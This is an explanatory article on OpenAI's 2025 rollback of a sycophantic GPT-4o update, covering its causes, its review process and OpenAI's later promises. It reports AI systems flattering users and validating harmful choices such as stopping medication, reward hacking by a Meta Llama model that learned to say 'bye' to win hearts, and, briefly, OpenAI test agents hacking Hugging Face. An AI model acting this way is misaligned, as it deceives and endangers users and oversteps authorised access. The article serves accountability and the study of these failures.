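# What OpenAI changed in launching and testing ChatGPT models after the 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

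## What was the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025?

GPT-4o was the default language model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in the spring of 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out a retrained version. Users soon noticed that it praised and agreed with them almost regardless of what they typed, and on 28 April the company began restoring the earlier version. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two explanations OpenAI published.

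AI researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users with flattery, agreement or validation at the expense of truth or the users' own interests. Users' slang for it is "glazing". After withdrawing the update, OpenAI made several promises about how it would test and announce later models.

### What counts as sycophancy

Flattery was the form of sycophancy that drew the most ridicule in April. Simon Willison's blog post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) described a Reddit user who had given ChatGPT a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and credited the user with "an incredible instinct". According to the title of the Reddit post, ChatGPT also recommended investing $30,000 in the business.

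Agreement with a false claim is easier to define. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who asserts that 18 − 12 is 5 and a model that answers 5 instead of 6. The researchers counted such an answer as sycophantic only if the model gave the right result when they asked the question neutrally, since otherwise it might just be bad at arithmetic. A model caves under pushback when it first answers correctly, then switches to the wrong answer after the user objects.

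Sycophancy also includes validation, where a model endorses a user's plan or feeling whether or not that is wise. CNN (2025) reported that one user told ChatGPT they had stopped their medication and were on a spiritual awakening journey. ChatGPT's reply began "I am so proud of you" and went on to honour the journey. Tom Gerken's BBC article, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, says OpenAI declined to comment on the case. Another user claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley by sacrificing three cows and two cats. In the screenshot CNN described, ChatGPT replied that the choice was not "wrong" and merely revealed what the user valued.

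These examples come from screenshots and posts that users chose to share, and several of the users were baiting the model. The toaster and the gag gift were jokes. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relays a Bloomberg report of someone who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and got them. The screenshots are evidence that the updated model could answer like this, but not of how often it did, and OpenAI gave no rate in either explanation. OpenAI did not dispute the pattern, though. Its first explanation called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described more serious behaviour, saying the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

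Researchers do not agree on where sycophancy begins. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with open agreement on checkable claims, 12 with open praise of the user and 11 with open validation of feelings. They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The experts rated caving under pushback as the most sycophantic. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while language that conveys deference averaged 0.21, close to neutral. About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but one expert's ratings poorly predicted another's (the reliability of a single rater was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect).

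The disagreement makes it harder to tell whether a model has improved. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in open-ended advice. A model can stick to a correct arithmetic answer when a user disputes it and still praise someone for stopping their medication. Most of the replies that made the news in April 2025 were flattery or validation, which have been studied less, so a later claim that a model is "less sycophantic" means little unless the reader knows which form its makers tested.

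### How OpenAI updates a ChatGPT model

ChatGPT users see one product name, but the model behind it changes several times a year. OpenAI described the process in its second explanation, in more detail than the public had from the first:

1. Engineers start from a base model, which has already gone through the long initial training that OpenAI calls pre-training.
2. They fine-tune it on a broad set of model answers, in the ordinary sense of "model": good examples, which people or existing AI systems have written.
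3. They run reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores each response, and the training then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. Staff review the resulting candidate with automated tests, hands-on trials and safety checks.
5. If the candidate looks good, a small number of real users get it in a trial.
6. OpenAI rolls it out to everyone.

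Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together make up post-training, which gives a model most of what users would call its personality. Reward signals can measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, or whether users like it, and the relative weight of these signals shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI's teams also test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into a single release candidate, which has to be reviewed as a whole.

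One of the standards in that scoring is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI had released a major revision ten weeks before the April update, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). The Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials of US federal agencies, quotes a passage that says the assistant should be "a firm sounding board" for a user's ideas and not "a sponge that doles out praise". By that standard, the gag-gift reply broke OpenAI's own rule. However, Ye and colleagues observe that the February 2025 section on sycophancy focused on users' opinions and claims, and that OpenAI added emotional and interpersonal behaviour to its account of the problem later.

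The review stage includes offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed or simulated conversations instead of with live users. These tests cover mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, among other things. In what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk to the candidate at length and judge how it feels to use. In spring 2025, safety evaluations were the tests that could stop a release. They dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions on subjects such as suicide and health. For models at the frontier of capability, the company also checks for severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and uses red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its faults.

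OpenAI then runs an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users. It compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two side-by-side answers, and patterns of use with those of everyone else. For big launches, the company also publishes a system card, which reports the safety testing. It had expected the April update to be fairly subtle. The update passed because good test scores and A/B results outweighed the doubts of some expert testers.

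OpenAI can change ChatGPT's behaviour more quickly, without any training, by rewriting its system prompt. This is a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI can rewrite it in hours, and did so in April.

### From rollout to rollback

The April update was one in a series of updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, and OpenAI counted five major ones since the model launched in ChatGPT in May 2024. It told users little about some of them. In the August 2024 entry of its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI listed "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and admitted that it could not say exactly how the model's responses had changed. In January 2025 it told users to expect more emoji, and in March it described GPT-4o as more "intuitive, creative, and collaborative".

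The new rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday the 25th. OpenAI's entry for that day listed better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to the model's responses that would make it more proactive. The next day, The Decoder (2025), a German AI news site, noted the lack of a detailed changelog. It also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality" but admitted that the model "glazes too much". The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025) reports that he had already agreed on the 25th with a user who found GPT-4o "very yes-man like".

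OpenAI spent the weekend watching early usage and feedback. On Sunday the 27th, Altman wrote that the personality had become "too sycophant-y and annoying", in a post that Fortune quoted in full, and promised fixes within days. The first fix, a change to the system prompt, went out late that night. A user known for extracting hidden instructions had copies of the prompt from before and after the change, and Willison (2025) set them side by side in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

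Willison later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the old phrase did not cause the sycophancy, and that other observers had reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. The new wording was a stopgap while the company dealt with the model itself.

The rollback started on Monday 28 April and took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. In a post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, Altman announced on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow. OpenAI published its first explanation on its website late that evening, according to VentureBeat (2025). The second followed on Friday 2 May.

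OpenAI did not specify which version it restored, calling it only "the previous GPT‑4o version". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as the version of 20 November 2024, but nothing in OpenAI's two explanations supports this, and OpenAI's release notes list two further updates between that date and April. Altman had blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", so if OpenAI went back only one update, to the late March model, users may have returned to a version whose manner he had already criticized.

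The rollback did not eliminate sycophancy from ChatGPT. María Victoria Carro, who directs research at an AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, told CNN that all current models showed some degree of it. After the rollback, CNN's Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It offered to explore the "philosophical or metaphorical sense" before adding that no evidence supported the literal one. Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, answered "Nah". This comparison is anecdotal because it rests on one question to each chatbot.

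### How the two explanations went down

In a short first post, OpenAI said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, listed some intended remedies, and raised the possibility of letting users choose from several default personalities. Willison called the post "relatively thin", though he thought it notable that the company had put anything on its news site at all. On OpenAI's own forum, in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user objected that by talking about a more "intuitive" personality, OpenAI was avoiding the real complaint about absurd and unearned praise. Outside experts doubted that the rollback would end the problem. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported on 1 May that they saw no easy fix, and Georgetown Law quotes the Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo telling Fortune that a full remedy would need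 substantial changes in how companies develop and train models.

The second post changed some minds. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, wrote that he was "delighted" with it and compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails, though this one explained a failure of personality. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, strongly recommended reading the post in full but argued that OpenAI's lax release process had foreshadowed the problem.

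Other critics thought that a fuller account of the process did not explain OpenAI's motive. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) reported the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's charge that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement". If so, the April model was an exaggerated result of ordinary commercial aims. The published facts cannot settle whether he was right. User approval counted both in training and in the decision to launch, which is consistent with both his charge and an honest misjudgement about what approval measures.

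The more concrete complaint was that OpenAI had described every stage of its review without publishing a score from any of them. At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had still released only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. It listed several open questions, including who had approved the update, how the update had scored on OpenAI's own metrics, what score would have stopped it, and whether OpenAI had ever told the users who received sycophantic answers that it now regarded those answers as a safety concern.

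## Why did OpenAI's review let the update through?

OpenAI says that training had made the model more sycophantic, and that a review with four kinds of check then found no evidence it considered strong enough to stop the launch. Outside research supports the first claim fairly well. The second is in dispute, because the New York Times later reported that OpenAI staff had called the update sycophantic before its release.

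### What went wrong in training

OpenAI said the April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data, and changes to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

OpenAI gave the most detail about the update's new reward signal, which was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It said the signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people click it for correct answers and for merely pleasant ones. OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward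 sycophancy.

Willison (2025) was surprised that the thumbs data seemed to be a new influence on the model, since OpenAI had collected it for a couple of years. In its first post, OpenAI said it already used thumbs feedback to teach its models. The two accounts are consistent if the April update was the first to reward the model directly for users' thumbs ratings, but OpenAI did not say this explicitly.

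Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, gave a shorter version of the same explanation, telling Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated feedback, according to Georgetown Law. On 28 April, the OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin gave a different explanation, writing that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI later attributed the problem to the training instead.

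### A worked example

A new reward can lead a model to flatter users even though nobody has told it to. The numbers used to illustrate this are invented, because OpenAI has not published its weights or scores.

Suppose a user submits a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on user feedback. The flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on user feedback, the total reward is:

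(1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × feedback score

| Weight on feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 | Candid |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Flattering |

The quality of each answer is the same in the first row as in the last. The primary reward still scores the candid answer higher by the same margin, but it has less weight.

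The example also shows how changes that pass their tests individually can fail when combined. Suppose the weight starts at 0.2 and three separate changes each effectively raise it by 0.07. An engineer who tests any one of them alone finds that the candid answer still scores higher, 0.69 to 0.61. With all three in place, the effective weight is 0.41 and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64.

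Reinforcement learning shifts the probabilities of a model's answers rather than simply picking the one with the highest reward, and the size of the shift depends on the strength of the optimisation, β. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard formula in which training multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e* to the power β × reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the starting model flatters 20% of the time and β is 10, a feedback weight of 0.2 lowers flattery to about 6%, while a weight of 0.5 raises it to about 40%. Doubling β at the higher weight raises it to about 65%.

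Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy rises if answers that endorse a user's false belief earn a higher reward on average than answers that correct it. Training amplifies this bias, which comes from the people whose preferences the reward reflects. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. However, the paper is about agreement with false claims, while most of the notorious April replies were praise or validation, so it makes OpenAI's explanation plausible without confirming it.

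### What happened when Meta tried something similar

Engineers at Meta tested this kind of reward on live users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much the training rewarded predicted "Love" reactions, the heart emoji users can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. They gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, with fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

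In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the lower weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and reduced helpfulness scores by 4%, while the higher weight raised hearts by 28% and reduced helpfulness by 16%. The tone became more "bubbly", and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The most heavily optimised version also started saying goodbye for no reason. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat, so farewells had come to predict hearts, and the word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of that version's answers, against 0.72% at baseline. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that training raises a score without improving what it was supposed to measure. A reviewer who looked only at live reactions would have chosen this version over the other two.

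Another Meta team decided against using such rewards directly, even though its stated goal was user engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and that a reward trained on those clicks reproduced ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. The reward also favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions. The team kept predicted clicks only as one aid in choosing sample answers for training.

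The evidence on memory is weaker. For the April model, the only evidence is OpenAI's own account. The company said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found an association between stored user profiles and more agreement with the user, though not in Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and found no increase from user context in OpenAI's later GPT-5.1. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) notes that whether a model mirrors a user's viewpoint depends on whether it can infer that viewpoint.

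### What each layer of review could see

OpenAI's review had four layers in April 2025, and only one consisted of tests that the company described as blocking.

| Layer | What it looked for | What it found in April | Could it stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Ability in maths, coding and chat; personality; general usefulness | Generally good results | OpenAI did not describe them as blocking |
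| Vibe checks | Whatever an experienced tester noticed | Concern about tone and style; the model "felt" slightly off | Not by themselves |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users; also answers on suicide and health | Nothing that held up the release | Yes |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model | Not formally, but the good results decided the matter |

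OpenAI's offline evaluations for launches did not track sycophancy, even though the Model Spec already discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Its researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not yet made this work part of the launch process. Georgetown Law points out that researchers had also published sycophancy test sets that anyone could use, but these might not have caught the April fault. A 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic, which Georgetown describes, used 266 factual misconceptions, and a model could correct all of them and still praise a bad business plan.

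Only the vibe checks found any sign of a problem. But a vague unease about style gives managers little to act on, especially when they have no score to compare with the previous model's.

OpenAI could have blocked the update based on its safety evaluations, but most of them dealt with malicious users. A sycophantic model may instead put at risk an ordinary user who asks a sincere question and gets too much encouragement. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block releases. It reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and did not say in either post whether red teamers had tested this update.

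The A/B test was the most influential part of the review, but it had a flaw that better statistics could not have fixed. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the new training had just begun to use as a reward signal. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably do well in a trial that counts them, even if it has become less honest. OpenAI conceded only that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. Han and colleagues found that their predictor of heart reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with live reactions across ten Meta models. They still wrote that on its own it would mainly capture positive tone, and advised using it only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

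A live trial can expose this kind of over-optimisation if users become dissatisfied quickly enough. For example, the twelfth version of Nie and colleagues' model scored unusually well on a reward model trained on user traffic, but real engagement fell during its seven-day A/B test. OpenAI got no comparable warning from its own trial, where users seemed to like the updated model.

### The decision to launch

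OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold an update with positive results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users in the trial, and a week later called this decision "the wrong call".

The decision was easier to defend at the time than it is now. A company that stopped every release some tester found slightly off would release very little. OpenAI says the testers had not named the fault, and their complaint about tone could have been a matter of taste. The company also says it builds its models for users, and users had apparently liked the update.

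The case against launching the update is that the stated purpose of OpenAI's vibe checks was to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss, so good results from those tests were a poor reason to discount the testers. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the vibe checks. OpenAI also had little to lose by waiting, since this was a routine update to a model people were already using. A few more days of testing would have given the testers time to work out what was bothering them.

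Georgetown Law links the decision to a wider decline in caution at OpenAI. It notes that many safety researchers had left over the previous year, that the Financial Times had reported cuts to the time and resources for safety testing, and that ten days before the update OpenAI had revised its framework for severe risks, dropping "mass manipulation" from the dangers it would check before release. These points are relevant to how OpenAI weighed speed against care, but they explain this particular failure less well, because a longer safety review would still have had no test for sycophancy.

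### What the New York Times reported

A New York Times investigation in November 2025 made the launch look less like an honest misreading of the evidence. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, OpenAI had labelled one version of the planned update "HH". This version became the favourite in A/B tests because users returned to ChatGPT more often. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for the chatbot's tone, did a vibe check and warned against releasing HH. The team found it too "sycophantic" and thought it mostly agreed with users just to keep the conversation going. Management put the engagement metrics first and approved it anyway.

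OpenAI had described the warning much more mildly. It said that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing" and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. This can mean that nobody raised sycophancy, which would contradict the other account. It can also mean only that sycophancy wasn't on the list of things to test for, in which case both accounts can be true, although OpenAI left out the most damaging part. The testers' own notes would show whether any of them raised it.

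The accounts also differ on what the A/B test showed. OpenAI wrote that users liked the model and listed patterns of use among its measures, but did not say which measure had mattered most. According to The Decoder, the deciding measure was how often people came back, and daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Turley and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had discussed the episode on a podcast that OpenAI (2025) released on 1 July. There, OpenAI said that time spent in ChatGPT was "very much not the thing we optimize for", but that it did care about long-term retention, because a user who comes back after three months must have found something of value. That may well be right over three months, but a daily or weekly return rate is closer to the short-term approval that OpenAI had blamed in its first post, and a model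 that flatters people could easily raise it.

OpenAI had described the version it restored as having "more balanced behavior". The newspaper identified it as the March version and reported that it also had sycophancy problems, which agrees with Altman's complaint in April about "the last couple of" updates. It could have been more balanced than its successor but still too flattering. If the March model was already sycophantic, the thumbs reward that OpenAI added in April cannot fully explain the problem, and the review had probably let a milder form of it through at least once before.

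### How much the defence explains

OpenAI's best defence is that it acted quickly, releasing its first fix two days after it finished the rollout. On OpenAI's podcast, two of its executives said that only a small fraction of power users had flagged the problem and that most people had not noticed it. They also said OpenAI's general approach is to update models often, learn from real use, and revert an update if it doesn't work.

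OpenAI's quick response did limit the harm. But if most users really did not notice the fault, that also exposes a weakness in the review, because an A/B test on a small sample of ordinary users had little chance of finding it. The quick response also depended on the fault being blatant. Goldman (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who warned that training a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Power users posting screenshots would be far less likely to catch such a model within a weekend.

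The lack of a sycophancy test also partly excuses OpenAI, because the launch process produced no failing score for anyone to ignore. But if the Times is right about the Model Behavior team's warning, management did not need a score to know what the problem was.

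## What exactly did OpenAI promise to change?

OpenAI promised in the second of its two explanations, on 2 May 2025, that doubts like those its testers had could stop future launches. It also made several other promises about testing and announcing updates. It had already promised in the first explanation, on 29 April, to give users more control over ChatGPT's personality and to use their feedback differently.

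Almost all of OpenAI's promises are about how it works. It did not promise to make ChatGPT less sycophantic by any amount, and said only that it would refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. Whether OpenAI kept its promises about process is therefore a separate question from whether its models became less sycophantic.

### The promises one by one

The first eight promises in the table date from 2 May and the last two from 29 April.

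| Promise | OpenAI's wording | What would show that OpenAI kept it | Could outsiders see this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch | "formally consider behavior issues" as "blocking concerns" | A written review rule, or a launch stopped for such a reason | Only if OpenAI discloses it |
| Act on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good | "we commit to blocking launches" | A case in which testers' doubts outweighed good A/B results | Only if OpenAI discloses it |
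| Add an opt-in alpha phase | "In some cases, we plan on introducing" | An invitation to users, and a trial before launch | Yes |
| Give spot checks more weight | "should be valued more in final decision-making" | Testers' reports, set beside the launch decisions | No |
| Add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process | "we're integrating sycophancy evaluations into that process" | Scores for each launch, and the effect of a bad one | Scores, if published; their effect, no |
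| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | "we're working to do this quickly" | New tests that would have caught the April fault | Offline tests, in part; A/B measures, no |
| Test adherence to the Model Spec better | "working to improve our confidence" | Regular scores for each part of the Spec | In part; outsiders can also run their own tests |
| Announce every update, with its known limitations | "whether 'subtle' or not" | A release note for each change, including its faults | Yes, though a silent change is hard to detect |
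| Give users more control over personality | "choose from multiple default personalities" | New settings in ChatGPT | Yes |
| Base training more on lasting satisfaction | "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" | The reward signals and their weights | No |

OpenAI also mentioned two looser aims. On 29 April it said it was "exploring" ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour, and on 2 May it said that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice would become "a more meaningful part of our safety work". Both statements are too vague to check, though the second turned out to be important.

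### How firm is the wording?

OpenAI uses the word "commit" only once in the two posts, when it promises to block launches. That promise closely fits the April case. But OpenAI did not say how strong a doubt must be to block a launch, so someone still has to decide, and a manager who thought the April warnings were too weak could dismiss the next ones for the same reason.

OpenAI committed much less firmly to the alpha phase. On 29 April it wrote of expanding ways for more users to test models and give feedback before deployment, and didn't limit this to certain cases. Three days later it gave a specific plan, but only for "some cases", wording that a single alpha test would satisfy.

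OpenAI promised notice of updates twice, in different terms. It said in its list of process changes that it would communicate about updates, subtle or not. In the lessons at the end of the same post, it said only "We'll try", and only for changes, even subtle ones, that could make a real difference to how people use ChatGPT. The second version would still have let OpenAI leave the April update unannounced if it had thought the effect on users too small to matter. The first is the better standard because it doesn't depend on OpenAI predicting what users will notice.

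The promise about spot checks may be stronger than it looks. OpenAI wrote that spot checks should count for more before it makes a model available to "any of our users". Taken literally, this means OpenAI should weigh testers' concerns before even the small group in an A/B test gets the model. That could make it harder for good A/B test results to override those concerns.

OpenAI promised sycophancy evaluations in its explanation of what went wrong, not in the list of six improvements that follows. It did not say which form of sycophancy it would test, so an evaluation of factual agreement alone would fulfill the promise as worded.

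OpenAI did not define "long-term user satisfaction" in its promise about feedback, and a person can be satisfied for years with an assistant that flatters them. It did not repeat the promise on 2 May, when it described in detail the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

None of the ten promises has a threshold, a date, a named decision-maker or an outside check. The closest any comes to a deadline is the word "quickly". OpenAI headed its first improvement "Explicitly approve model behavior for each launch" but did not say who would approve it. It also candidly warned that its evaluations would not catch everything and would sometimes lag behind what it learned from real use, so another sycophantic release would not by itself prove that OpenAI had broken a promise.

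### What counts as kept, diluted or overtaken

Three verdicts cover what can happen to a promise:

- **Kept:** OpenAI did what it said, as worded. A hedged promise is easier to keep than a firm one.
- **Diluted:** OpenAI did it in a weaker or narrower form, or did it for a while and then let it lapse.
- **Overtaken:** OpenAI replaced it with a different measure, or events made it moot.

It can be hard to tell a diluted promise from an overtaken one. Suppose OpenAI publishes a sycophancy score for several models and then stops. The promise is overtaken if a broader test that still measures sycophancy replaces the old one, and diluted if the new test leaves sycophancy out or there is no new test.

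Some of these verdicts can only be provisional. Outsiders can see whether ChatGPT has new personality settings, but not how much weight a tester's opinion had in a meeting. The promise to block launches is especially hard to check, because a launch that never happens leaves little trace and a delayed one can look like an ordinary schedule change. Neither a lack of public evidence nor OpenAI's word alone is enough to establish whether the company kept such a promise.

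Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. The figure suggests that OpenAI now measures sycophancy, but it doesn't show that a bad result would have stopped the launch.

OpenAI's promise about the Model Spec is also complicated by the company's continuing revisions to it. OpenAI published some early results in February 2025 on how well its models followed the Spec, so it can release such scores. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and care, and said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version. A fair comparison of an older model with a newer one has to use the same version of the Spec for both.

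### Did OpenAI write behaviour problems into a formal policy?

OpenAI said it needed to treat behaviour issues as launch-blocking "like we do other safety risks". *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), by the analyst firm Constellation Research, opens with the idea that companies should test personality quirks as they would any safety risk. OpenAI has a written policy for the most severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. It published the second version on 15 April 2025, seventeen days before it made the promise.

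The table compares the procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with what the company promised for behaviour.

| | Severe risks, under the framework | Behaviour problems, under the 2 May promises |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Written descriptions of "High" and "Critical" capability | "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" |
| Who reviews the evidence | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders | Not stated |
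| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, with oversight by a board committee | Not stated |
| What OpenAI publishes | Scope of tests, results and reasons for deployment, for major launches | Known limitations of each update |
| Outside check | Third-party tests, if OpenAI considers them warranted and feasible | None |

The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

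Sycophancy would probably not qualify, mainly because the harm must be immediate or irremediable. A model that encourages bad decisions usually does harm gradually, and OpenAI can withdraw it, as it did in April. Even a rare harm could meet the severity test, because with 500 million weekly users, grave injury to one in 100,000 would mean 5,000 people. Nobody has shown that the April update did anything like that.

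The framework would also rarely cover a personality update, because a model can become much more flattering without becoming any more capable. OpenAI applies the framework to updates that might plausibly reach one of the capability thresholds, such as incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

Of the four behaviour problems in the May promise, only deception appears among the framework's categories. It falls under "Undermining Safeguards", one of several areas that OpenAI studies but does not yet track as closely as the main three. Deception there means a model working against the controls placed on it, which is a different problem from telling a user that a bad plan is brilliant.

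### What happened to persuasion

Persuasion was the closest thing to sycophancy in OpenAI's earlier policy. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI removed it in the April 2025 revision and said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

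OpenAI's reasons in the framework were that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would keep studying its models' persuasive and "relational" capabilities, including their effects on emotional well-being. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue, or fold it into its existing guidelines.

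Zvi Mowshowitz, who had accused OpenAI of optimising for engagement, called the removal of persuasion the big change he was "definitely not okay with". In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he noted that OpenAI had not even kept it as a research category. He had thought its inclusion was one of the best features of the first version, since other companies' frameworks lacked it.

However, OpenAI might not have caught the April update's sycophancy even if it had kept persuasion in the framework. Persuasion usually means changing what someone believes, while a sycophantic model mostly confirms what they already believe. A test of whether GPT-4o could persuade people of a political opinion might not have shown that it would praise a user for stopping their medication.

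### Later revisions

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk, which partly restores what OpenAI had removed a year earlier. But OpenAI defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no risk tiers for manipulation, though it sets them for the other three risks. It also argues that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than evaluating a model beforehand, whereas for sycophancy it had promised a check that could stop the release.

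The new policy sets a lower severity threshold, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. This hardly helps with sycophancy, because any harm would probably be spread over many separate conversations.

The next pressure to revise the Preparedness Framework came from cybersecurity. In July 2026, during testing, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites that incident and the hacking ability of a coming model, Astra, as reasons for a broader approach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the plan the same day. OpenAI wanted better monitoring, stronger isolation of its test systems and more evidence that its models behave as intended. It mentioned deception and dishonesty, but it was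 concerned with agents that cheat in training or break into systems. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement when it referred to the framework.

Neither framework lists sycophancy or personality among the risks that can stop a launch. This does not break the May promise, because OpenAI said it would adjust its "safety review process", not that it would amend a public policy. OpenAI may have an internal rule, but outsiders would not be able to read it or tell when OpenAI changes it.

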